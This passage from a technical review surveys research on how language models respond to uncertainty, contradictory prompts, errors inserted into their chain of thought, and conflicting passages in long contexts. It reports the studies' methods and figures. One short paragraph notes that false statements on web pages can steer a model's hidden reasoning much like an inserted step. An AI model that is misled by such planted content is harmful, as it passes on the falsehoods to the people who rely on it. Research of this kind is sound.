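A second group, the entropy neurons, acts on all the scores at once. Their output has almost no direct effect on any token's score, but it increases the overall size of the model's internal state, which the network rescales to a standard size just before it computes the scores. The rescaling shrinks everything else in the state, so the scores move closer together. Like a higher temperature, this makes the probabilities more even while the ranking of the tokens barely changes. In the extreme, it would spread probability evenly over the vocabulary,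 apart from the effect of constants that some models add after the rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

In practice the effect is much smaller than that. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by a repeat. During the repeat, the model can copy the earlier text, and its entropy drops sharply. When they kept the strongest entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy fell by up to 70% more. The neuron thus makes the model slightly less confident, which slightly increases the loss when the copied token is right and avoids a very large loss when it is wrong.

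These experiments concern uncertainty in general. Stolfo and colleagues did not test contradictory prompts, and a repeated passage contains no contradiction. The same neurons could become active when inputs conflict, but one group would move the output towards common words, while the other would flatten the probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

### Attention on long inputs

Softmax also appears inside the network, where each attention head uses it to turn scores into weights on the tokens of the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that these weights must spread out if the input becomes long enough. If δ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest score and n is the number of tokens, then at a temperature of 1

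largest weight ≤ e^δ / n

The proof also has to show that δ can't keep growing with n. The vocabulary is finite, and each attention layer computes weighted averages, which stay within the range of the values being averaged. The scores therefore have fixed limits however long the input is, and the largest weight approaches 0 as n grows.

How soon this matters depends on δ. On about 4,000 tokens of program code, the heads of Google's Gemma 2B had an average δ of 5.69. For a head with that value, the formula limits the weight on any one token to 7.4% at that length. But the largest δ was 14.78, and for that head the formula sets no limit below 100% until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. So some heads can still focus on a single token in a fairly long text.

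Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused sharply on the right item at that size, but spread its weights more and more evenly as they kept doubling the number of items. In Gemma 2B, the attention entropy of heads in the first block also rose when the researchers asked for the maximum of longer sequences.

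This result concerns input length, so it can't explain the near-uniform phase in the arithmetic chains, which always have eleven tokens. Evenly spread attention also doesn't imply evenly spread output probabilities, and Li and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. Long inputs could still indirectly affect how a model handles a conflict, for instance if the one sentence that would settle it receives too little attention among thousands of others.

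Attention can also fail by becoming too concentrated. *SSA* (2025) describes cases in which an unusually large input value draws nearly all of a head's attention to one token, whether or not that token is relevant. Softmax therefore gives no general reason to expect a drift towards uniformity.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

In the experiments closest to a conflict, models give probability to specific candidate answers. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts containing solved examples of several tasks in random order. In one set, 20 examples give the sum of two numbers in digits, 20 in English, 20 in French and 20 in Spanish. The prompt ends with a new problem such as 91 + 83. The four groups conflict because each implies a different answer, though no example is false.

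On one such prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, leaving about 2% for the rest of the vocabulary. The split was uneven even though each task had the same number of examples. Preferences differed between models. Llama-3 70B favoured digits, Qwen-1.5 72B favoured English, and GPT-3.5 showed no strong preference on this set but strongly favoured naming capitals on another.

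Xiong and colleagues describe the output as approximately a weighted sum:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The formula sums over the possible tasks. In each term, the first factor is what the model would output if it performed only that task, and the second is the weight the prompt gives to the task. Xiong and colleagues call the formula an over-simplification. The Bayesian prediction for the arithmetic chains has the same form, with explanations of the error in place of tasks.

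They also trained a GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters from scratch on eight retrieval tasks, each requiring the model to return the character at a particular position in an eight-character string. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task, while the test prompts mixed examples of two. When half the examples in a prompt returned the second character and half returned the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, and the probabilities shifted as the proportions changed.

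Xiong and colleagues did not design their experiment to test the hypothesis of Kang and colleagues, but the result is also evidence about it. The model had never seen a mixed prompt, so a drift towards the best constant guess would have spread its probability over many characters. Instead, it split its probability between the two supported answers. However, each example was familiar by itself, so the prompts may not have been unfamiliar enough to cause that drift.

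Xiong and colleagues gave prompts containing examples of six tasks to Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In larger models, more of the six tasks' answers generally appeared among the six most probable outputs. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also gave the answers probabilities closer to each task's share of the examples, including when half the examples belonged to one task. The measure of closeness covers only the six answers, so it doesn't show how much probability went to other outputs. Still, as size increases, the trend is towards weighting each answer by its task's share of the examples, which produces uneven probabilities when one task has half of them.

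The final text would not show this, because after the first token the models tended to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. If the first token belongs to the French answer, the model completes that answer in French with high confidence.

### When a candidate is hard to compute

The split was less clean on a harder set of tasks, where the examples asked for the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case. All three large models gave almost no probability to the two last-letter answers and a relatively large share to outputs that none of the tasks would produce. Xiong and colleagues report only the total probability of these other outputs, which could be concentrated on one wrong letter or spread over many. This case therefore neither supports nor excludes a partial drift towards uniform predictions.

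Bartsch and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty with number sequences. The OpenAI model they tested usually ranked the second valid continuation above every wrong one. When asked to pick the formula behind the sequence from several options, however, it ranked the second valid formula above all the wrong ones in at most 30% of cases. They suggest that alternative formulas take more computation to find than alternative numbers. The sequences are ambiguous, not contradictory, but the result probably applies to contradictory inputs too, since a model can divide its probability between two answers only if it can compute both.

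### One corrupted example among several

Jiao and colleagues gave their prompts with one corrupted example to four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task the models had to infer an arithmetic operator, and in the other the meaning of invented words. The corruption lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 on the operator task. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained seven correct examples and one corrupted one.

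When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model with uniform predictions would not favor that operator over other wrong ones. Because of this pattern, Jiao and colleagues speculated that the models encode both rules, and they then examined the models' internal states and the attention heads that react to the corrupted example.

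They also estimated the probability of each operator from the internal state at successive layers, using prompts that asked for the rule itself. These are the values for the latest layer they show:

| Prompt | Correct operator | Corrupted operator | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples correct | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.468 |
| One example corrupted | 0.393 | 0.221 | 0.386 |

The last column follows by subtraction. If the conflict had pushed the output towards uniformity, the probability of everything else should have risen, but it fell by 0.08. The corrupted operator gained more probability than the correct one lost. It also received 36% of the two operators' combined probability, whereas a model that matched the proportions in a prompt with seven correct examples and one corrupted one would give it about 12%. The model gave too much weight to the minority operator and showed no sign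 of a general loss of confidence. If the table gives averages over many prompts, though, confident but opposite answers on different prompts could explain some of the apparent split.

### Words from the context gain probability

A language model can give a word a higher probability just because the word appeared earlier in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They placed a sentence or a single random word before a factual question and compared the output probabilities with those for the question alone. A word from the added text typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without that text, and adding the text could multiply this by 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

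In Llama-3.1-8B, putting a sentence about another country before a question can change the answer. Asked which continent Greece is on, the model gave "Europe" the highest probability. When the question followed the sentence "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia", the order reversed, with "Asia" first and "Europe" second. When only the word "Asia" came before the question, "Europe" stayed first and "Asia" was second.

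On average, the correct answer to the questions about capital cities stayed in first place, while the word from the context rose from about 1,757th to about 37th. The average scores of both words went up, the context word's by more, so the context moved one particular word closer to the top rather than flattening the output.

Niu and colleagues point out that their prompts do not contain a conflict. The sentence about Iraq is true and implies nothing about Greece. Even when they used a false sentence, they asked about something else. One prompt stated that "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The most probable token in Llama-3.1-8B was still the first part of the correct answer, Abuja. Based on the differences in scores, it was 2.4 times as probable as Berlin, which ranked second, and 7.4 times as probable as Moscow, which ranked fourth. Berlin,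 Germany's actual capital, does not appear in the prompt, so the false statement about Germany evidently raised its probability.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025). They combined factual questions with irrelevant sentences to make 106 million prompts and looked at each model's three most probable answers. In Llama-3, all three came from the question in about 48% of cases and from the context in about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the top three included answers from both.

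In a sample of 500 answers that came from the context, 84% belonged to the category the question called for. For example, after a sentence about the Honda Civic, the model changed its answer about a film's original language from French to Japanese. The context in these tests was distracting rather than contradictory, but the models did not fall back on the most common words of the language. Any fallback would more likely be a guess within the right category, much as the near-uniform output of the arithmetic networks covers numbers and leaves out the operators and the arrow.

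### The case that could still produce an even spread

None of these studies shows a large model giving near-uniform output under contradictory input. The measured outputs favour particular candidates, sometimes the wrong ones. This is good evidence against a general drift, at least in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but it is based on only a few probabilities per prompt. None of the studies reports how far the output distribution is from uniform on conflicting prompts, and none tests the largest models of 2026.

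These experiments might also miss the effect because the large models were mostly given candidates they could compute easily, such as a continent or a simple sum. A verification-only network can output a nearly even spread because it can't compute the right answer. A better test would use a problem like 7,483 × 6,259 with a written result of 46,536,094. The correct product must end in 7, because 3 × 9 = 27, so the written result is wrong, but this check gives no information about the other digits. A model that could perform the check but not the multiplication might spread its probability for a middle digit almost evenly over the ten possibilities, with an entropy near 2.30 nats, while a model that could also multiply would put most of its probability on the correct digit.

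## When a model's own reasoning contradicts the question

In the arithmetic experiments, the answer comes right after the step, so a small transformer must respond to a conflict immediately. A large model can usually write hundreds more words after a faulty step, and it may redo the calculation or say that something is wrong before it answers.

To study how large models use their reasoning, researchers stop a model partway through it, change part of the text and let the model continue. They place the altered text in the context as if the model had written it.

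The method dates from 2023 or earlier. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, credit Lanham and colleagues (2023) with a version that removed reasoning steps or asked for the answer early, to test whether a model needed its reasoning. Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt instead of changing the reasoning, and the models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias.

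### What can follow an error

Suppose a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. If someone inserts "3 + 4 = 6" into the model's reasoning, the question still implies $18, but the reasoning implies that she sells ten eggs and earns $20.

A model that ends with $20 has followed the error. One that writes "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7" and ends with $18 has corrected it openly, and one that answers $18 without mentioning the mistake has recovered silently. These outcomes only partly match the stepwise, skip-step and mixed modes of the small transformers.

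| Outcome | Closest mode | Why the match can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the error | stepwise | A wrong answer can have another cause |
| Recovers silently | skip-step | The model may have redone the faulty step in new text |
| Corrects the error openly | none | The small transformers could not write another step |
| Gives different answers in repeated runs | possibly mixed | Each run may be confident after writing different steps |

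In both open correction and the mixed mode, the network detects that the question and the step disagree. The small transformer must still output an answer, and it spreads its probability. A large model can output "Wait" and work out the missing result over the next few tokens. If the small transformer's near-even spread comes from detecting an error without being able to correct it in time, letting it write more tokens before answering may be enough to remove the spread.

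### Right answers after wrong reasoning

The duck problem comes from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought and stopped right after a calculation error. Four other models continued from there. One was Qwen3-4B, and the others were R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which were trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. All four write a thinking section before a separate final answer.

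On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the R1 models gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases even though their thinking had ended with a wrong result. They corrected the error within their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. Silent recovery, where only the final answer is corrected, was somewhat less common on the harder competition problems of MATH500, at 41–59%.

Qwen3-4B corrected itself much more often while thinking, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. It recovered silently in another 20.1% on GSM8K. (For MATH500, the main text of the paper gives a silent rate of 10.8% and an appendix gives 5.8%.)

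Phan and colleagues classify a recovery by whether the thinking ended with the correct result. They would therefore count it as an open correction if a model replaced the 6 with a 7 while thinking, even if it never wrote "Wait" or mentioned the change.

The error also lowered accuracy on the GSM8K problems, from about 84% to at most 61% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model and from 96% to 63% for Qwen3-4B.

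The models might recover silently because they memorised the answers to these public problems, or because they ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again from the question. Phan and colleagues tested for memorisation by having GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and names. They tested whether the models ignored the reasoning by removing the question in one version and making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. They also tried ending the thinking immediately after the error. The table shows silent recovery on GSM8K under each condition.

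| Model | Original test | Rewritten problems | Question removed | Answer refers to thinking | Thinking ends at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

The rewritten problems are good evidence against memorisation, but the other controls are weaker. Removing the question doesn't remove its numbers, because the injected reasoning repeats that the woman eats three eggs and bakes with four. A model can add 3 and 4 again from there. A model can also write "Based on my thinking above" and then start over.

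In the published example, the largest R1 model reasons a second time in its final answer. Its thinking section arrives at $20, but the final answer then adds 3 and 4 to get 7, subtracts 7 from 16 and multiplies the remaining 9 by 2 to get $18. This looks like skip-step reasoning when compared with the thinking section, but it also looks stepwise because $18 follows from the final answer's own steps. To test whether the model can skip the faulty step, an experimenter would have to make it output the number directly after the thinking section.

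The last column shows that more thinking doesn't always help. Qwen3-4B answered 80.5% of the problems correctly when its thinking stopped at the error, but recovered, silently or openly, on 63% when it could continue thinking.

### One bad step or a whole bad start

Models recover much better from some alterations than from others. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, worked with nine open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and changed each model's own reasoning. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They intervened at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the chain, in one of seven ways:

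- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters scattered through the current step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The model then continued eight times from each altered chain. Von Recum and colleagues counted a problem as a success if at least five of the eight answers were correct. By this measure, most models recovered almost completely from most alterations. Recovery was weakest in the smallest model and after early interventions. For the two strongest models, recovery stayed above 99% even after as many as five wrong steps with room to reason between them.

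A majority threshold, however, overstates how often a model is correct. If 80% of a model's continuations are correct, it will pass the test on 94% of problems. The threshold also hides cases where the answers split between the question's answer and the one the error implies, and these splits are the most relevant to how models handle a conflict.

On the mathematics problems, the most harmful alteration was the paraphrase, which contains no error. The models' reasoning normally expresses doubt in about 15% of sentences, with phrases such as "let me check". The paraphrases removed many of these phrases, and the models continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning. After the other alterations, doubt rose sharply at first and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from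 a Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning more than three times as long on average.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that models recovered far less well. They started the model's thinking section with a complete thought that the model had not written. The thought was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated problem, a solution to a slightly different version of the question, or an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer. The tests covered mathematics, science and programming, mainly with R1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

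All four kinds lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Yet when Yang and colleagues showed the models the same thoughts and asked whether they were any use for the question, the larger models recognised the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Being able to detect a problem when asked evidently doesn't mean that a model will act on it while reasoning. (Wrong solutions to the right question were hard to recognise even when asked.)

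Larger models sometimes did worse. When the thought was only the first tenth of an irrelevant solution, the smallest R1 model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures on these openings. In 28 of them, the model continued with the irrelevant material. In 29, it stopped at least once to check itself, but checked only its work on the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after wrong solutions and after full-length solutions to a slightly different question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

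The source of the text may explain part of the contrast, since von Recum and colleagues altered each model's own reasoning and Yang and colleagues did not. It can't explain all of it, because the R1 models usually recovered from the openings that Phan and colleagues used, which GPT-5 wrote. The amount of bad text probably matters too, since a full wrong solution gives the model a complete argument and often a stated answer, while a single wrong sum leaves the rest of the problem intact. Von Recum and colleagues also tested only problems that even a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve.

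The two studies agree more closely on unrelated openings than their headline results suggest. In von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, adding "Wait" to the end of an unrelated passage early in the chain of reasoning raised the success rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so the average rate without it was at most 79.5%.

### Harder tasks make the reasoning matter more

Jia and Mu changed one step in 7,691 chains that had led Google's Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer. They deleted everything after the changed step and let the model continue, which gave 21,238 continuations. The next table compares three models on GSM8K, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In each cell, the first number is the model's normal accuracy and the second is the share of altered chains that ended in a wrong answer.

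| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| R1, 7 billion | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model relies more on its written reasoning as a task becomes harder for it. The MMLU results for Gemma are their cleanest evidence, because the format and the alterations are the same across subjects. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

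This agrees with the harder-question test in the arithmetic experiments. A faulty step does little harm if the model can easily reach the answer without it.

But accuracy alone doesn't predict how much a model relies on its steps. Gemma on BBH and Llama on GSM8K have nearly the same normal accuracy, yet altered chains led Gemma to a wrong answer more than three times as often. The R1 model had low rates of such errors throughout, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training in reasoning. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B even recovered more often on the harder problems, perhaps because longer reasoning gave it more chances to notice the error.

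The type of error matters too. Jia and Mu crossed two types of alteration with an easy and a hard task for Gemma:

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic in BBH |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A false claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%. These shares depend on the mix of cases, and only 1,946 continuations combined a numerical change with a harder task. On multistep arithmetic, switching from words to numbers more than tripled the share of wrong answers.

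A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the error. If the model had only just got the question right, any change to its reasoning might lead it to a different answer. Jia and Mu found that words from the altered step reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ignored the change, so at least some models did use the error. Repeating the test with harmless rewordings of the same steps would show how many answers change without an error.

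Two people classified a sample of 500 continuations and agreed every time on which ones had followed the error. In the randomly drawn part of the sample, they found that 0% did so for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BBH, where the automatic labels overcounted and gave 44%. The rate still rises with difficulty, but less steeply than under the automatic labels.

The distinction between silent recovery and open correction proved much less reliable. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that ended correctly, using four versions of the instructions. The share classified as silent recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the versions, so a percentage for "hidden" correction means little without the exact definition used.

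### How far confidence falls

Counting answers can't show whether a model split its probability between the question's answer and the error's. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, come closer by measuring the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. They take the margin between the score of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival, and compute how much of it disappears after they corrupt a step:

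loss of margin = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

They also scale both margins by the typical spread of the model's scores, but this scaling cancels out here. A result of 0 means that the corruption changed nothing. If the clean answer was correct, 100 means that the correct answer is now tied with the highest-scoring alternative, and anything above 100 means that the alternative now scores higher.

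On GSM8K, the average loss was above 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, it was 84.3 for Llama, 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder, and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B. The negative value means the corrupted chains made Gemma more confident in the correct answer. None of the three modes would produce this increase, since a stepwise network would lose confidence, a skip-step network would not change, and a mixed network would become less certain.

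A margin of 0 can describe very different outputs, such as an even split between two answers or an even spread over 97. The average margin can also combine cases where the correct answer stays far ahead with cases where it falls far behind. Ye and colleagues delete every step after the corrupted one, so some of the loss may come from the missing steps rather than the error. This could matter most on GSM8K, where a model needs several calculations to reach the answer.

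### The last line of the reasoning

The most serious objection to many of these experiments is that the model may be copying a stated answer and not following the steps. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 18", and someone who corrupts the final steps will often change that line as well. A drop in accuracy could then come from the changed line alone.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the two by combining correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines. The models read the question and the finished chain, then gave an answer. These are the shares of correct answers:

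| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| corrupted | correct | 0.95 | 0.987 |
| correct | wrong | 0.40 | 0.353 |
| corrupted | wrong | 0.02 | 0.047 |

Corrupting the steps had little effect when the answer line was correct, but when the line was wrong, the model reached the right answer less than half the time, even with perfect steps. An experimenter who corrupted only the steps would conclude that the model ignores its reasoning, while one who also corrupted the answer line would conclude that the model depends on it.

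The steps do have some influence, however. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40 in the smaller model and from 0.047 to 0.353 in the larger. Garcia emphasises that the steps have little effect when the line is correct, but they have a much larger effect when it is wrong.

A second test removed the answer line. In the original chains, corrupting the last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. Without the line, the same corruption lowered it only from 96% to 92%. A model with 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the chain, but in only 2% when the same answer came in a header before the question.

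Garcia also checked whether models treat their own reasoning differently. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line in 69% of the chains it had written and in 63% of chains from the dataset, which is no clear difference. A 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, so instruction tuning can't be the main cause.

The effect was weaker in larger models. With the same wording, the Qwen 2.5 models followed a wrong line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. But size isn't the only factor, since two other models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed one in 30% and 48% of cases.

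The objection applies most directly to experiments that show a model a finished chain. Phan and colleagues, Jia and Mu, and von Recum and colleagues instead cut the chain off and let the model write the rest, so no old answer line remains at the end. An altered step can still state an answer, as some of the false claims that Jia and Mu inserted do. The full-length wrong solutions that Yang and colleagues used also tend to end with a stated answer, which may have made them harder to recover from. A stated answer can't explain the damage from the short irrelevant openings, which stop long before any conclusion.

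Garcia found that an R1 model with 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer line 98% of the time, even though the steps above it were correct. Phan and colleagues got a contrasting result when an R1 model of about the same size continued from a wrong sum that GPT-5 had written. In 55% of cases, the model's thinking ended with a wrong conclusion but its final answer was right.

The likely reason is how much the models could write when answering. Given only the question, Garcia's R1 model answered 1% of the problems correctly and Qwen 2.5-3B answered 6%, but Qwen reached 56% when it could write its own chain of reasoning first. The models evidently had to answer without working anything out, so they had no competing answer from the question by the time they responded. In that setting, the conflict is between the steps and the last line, and skip-step reasoning from the question is hardly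 possible. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, by contrast, the final answer contained a fresh calculation.

### When the alteration changes the behaviour

Another objection is that altering a step, even without an answer line, may change how the model uses its reasoning. The experiment then wouldn't show how the model normally uses it. A sentence the model would never have written might trigger checks that its own mistakes don't.

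Some evidence suggests that the style of a text changes how a model treats its content. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model, one R1 model responded, "Wait, actually, that's correct". It had found nothing wrong with the step, so the unfamiliar wording presumably prompted the check. The paraphrase, by contrast, made the models less likely to check.

Phan and colleagues also found that when an R1 model's thinking went wrong on GSM8K without an inserted error, its final answer was right only 7–11% of the time, compared with at least 55% after an inserted error. Taken at face value, the results from inserted errors greatly overstate how often models recover from their own mistakes.

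But a model's own mistakes occur mostly on problems it finds difficult, where a second attempt is also likely to fail, while the inserted errors affect every problem, including the many it can easily solve. A fair comparison would sample the same model repeatedly on one problem until it makes a mistake, then insert a similar mistake into one of its correct chains. Yang and colleagues partly did this by using wrong solutions that a small R1 model had produced without deliberate corruption. The larger models recovered from these poorly, though the errors still came from a different model.

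All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest whose reasoning researchers altered has 70 billion parameters. The method requires writing into the model's reasoning, which anyone can do if the model's weights are public. Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 because the companies offered them only through their own interfaces and gave users no access to the thinking process. Newer models offered on the same terms cannot be tested this way either.

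Outsiders can still influence hidden reasoning indirectly. If a model searches the web or runs code during its reasoning, the results become part of the text it continues from. A false statement on a web page can then have much the same effect as a step inserted into the reasoning, although the model may be able to distinguish the statement from its own reasoning.

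## When passages contradict each other or what the model has learned

When passages contradict each other or what a model learned in training, its answer depends on how firmly it has stored the fact and on features of the text, such as how often a claim appears and where. Most studies of these conflicts record only which answer the model chose, though a few also measure probabilities.

### One answer from several passages

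Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in up to 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one version, the capital of Xaltruvia is Dralveth in one statement, Fyrundell in another and Zequarith in the third. The country and its capitals are invented, so the model has no memory of them and no answer is correct. The researchers varied the statements' order, their layout and how often each appeared (once, twice or five times), then asked for the capital.

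They computed the probability of each of the three names for eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They also had these models and two small OpenAI models write an answer with greedy decoding. Of the written answers, 82.6% gave a single name, 14.2% gave more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share that gave a single name ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma-2-9B.

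Kurfalı and Östling describe the wording of the single answers as confident, but the probabilities behind those answers could still be nearly tied. Rescaling also removes any probability assigned to other outputs, and the main analysis uses only the highest-ranked name. That name matched the written answer in 67.9% of cases on average, so a preference found with one method may not appear with the other.

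The totals also exclude GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models that handled the conflict best. In a pilot with 50 documents, both consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to choose. The researchers did not test them further because they did this so reliably, and to save money.

A later experiment found almost no such warnings, even from a newer model. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) describes a test of 12 models that recorded only their answers. The researchers inserted two contradictory sentences into a collection of news articles. For example, the sentences named different people as the original lead vocalist of an invented band. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 conflicting cases. With about 25,000 words, it gave both names in 13. No other model gave both in more than 1% of cases.

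However, the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which left little room for a warning, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest thinking-effort setting. When the researchers removed that sentence in a smaller set of tests, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority.

Kurfali (2026) uses the term "conflict blindness" for cases where a model gives one answer that part of the context supports and doesn't mention the incompatible evidence. This differs from hallucination, where nothing in the context supports the answer.

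"Blindness" is too strong a word if it means that models can't detect the conflict. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, checked whether models recognised contradictions between documents, partly by asking which side each document supported, and found that they did in more than 89.8% of cases. A model may recognise a problem when asked about it and still ignore it during another task, as with the unhelpful thoughts that Yang and colleagues inserted into models' reasoning.

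### Repetition, names and language

Kurfalı and Östling express each influence as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds that a model chooses a statement. When the statements were together at the start of the document, repeating one five times multiplied its odds by 63 for Llama-3.1-8B, 26 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures are based on probabilities. In the written answers, the ratio for Llama-3.3-70B was about 138, so repetition strongly affected the largest model too.

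A preference for repeated claims can be reasonable. Five independent reports are better evidence than one, but five copies of the same report are not. Naphade tested how models handle this difference, using 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and paragraphs from the web. The models received either different paragraphs that opposed their initial answer or paraphrases of a single opposing paragraph.

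| Model | Answers changed by different paragraphs | Answers changed by paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with agreement. But text quality may explain part of the gap. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different paragraphs came straight from web pages, and one published sample is only a bibliography entry. A clean paraphrase could be more persuasive than a messy paragraph even if repetition had no effect. A fairer test would have the same language model rewrite both sets.

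Repetition mattered less when the model started with one paragraph on each side. Different paragraphs then had relatively more influence on Llama-3.1-70B, although paraphrases still sometimes worked better on smaller models.

Repeating text doesn't always make an answer more likely. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports that exact repetition helps when the answer directly continues the repeated wording but hurts when the model must retrieve the answer in a new clause. This harm doesn't occur with every prompt. Kurfalı and Östling also asked their question after the document had ended, and repetition helped.

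Some influences on a model's choice have no value as evidence. In the first layout, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith as the capital were 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth, although both names are invented. Östling and Kurfalı found a similar bias between languages by swapping the languages of the two conflicting sentences. Most models chose statements in Russian less often than chance, and several favoured Chinese. Models also tended to prefer statements in the language of the question.

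### Early or late text

The abstract of *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* lists recency, a preference for later text, among the models' strong and consistent biases, but the results section states that there is no general recency effect. Each description fits part of the data. The following table shows the odds of a model choosing the last of the three statements relative to the first when each appears once. The last two columns are products of the paper's odds ratios for position and layout.

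| Model | Together at the start | Spread evenly through the text | Near the end, 5% apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.5 | 5.5 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 7.3 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 5.8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

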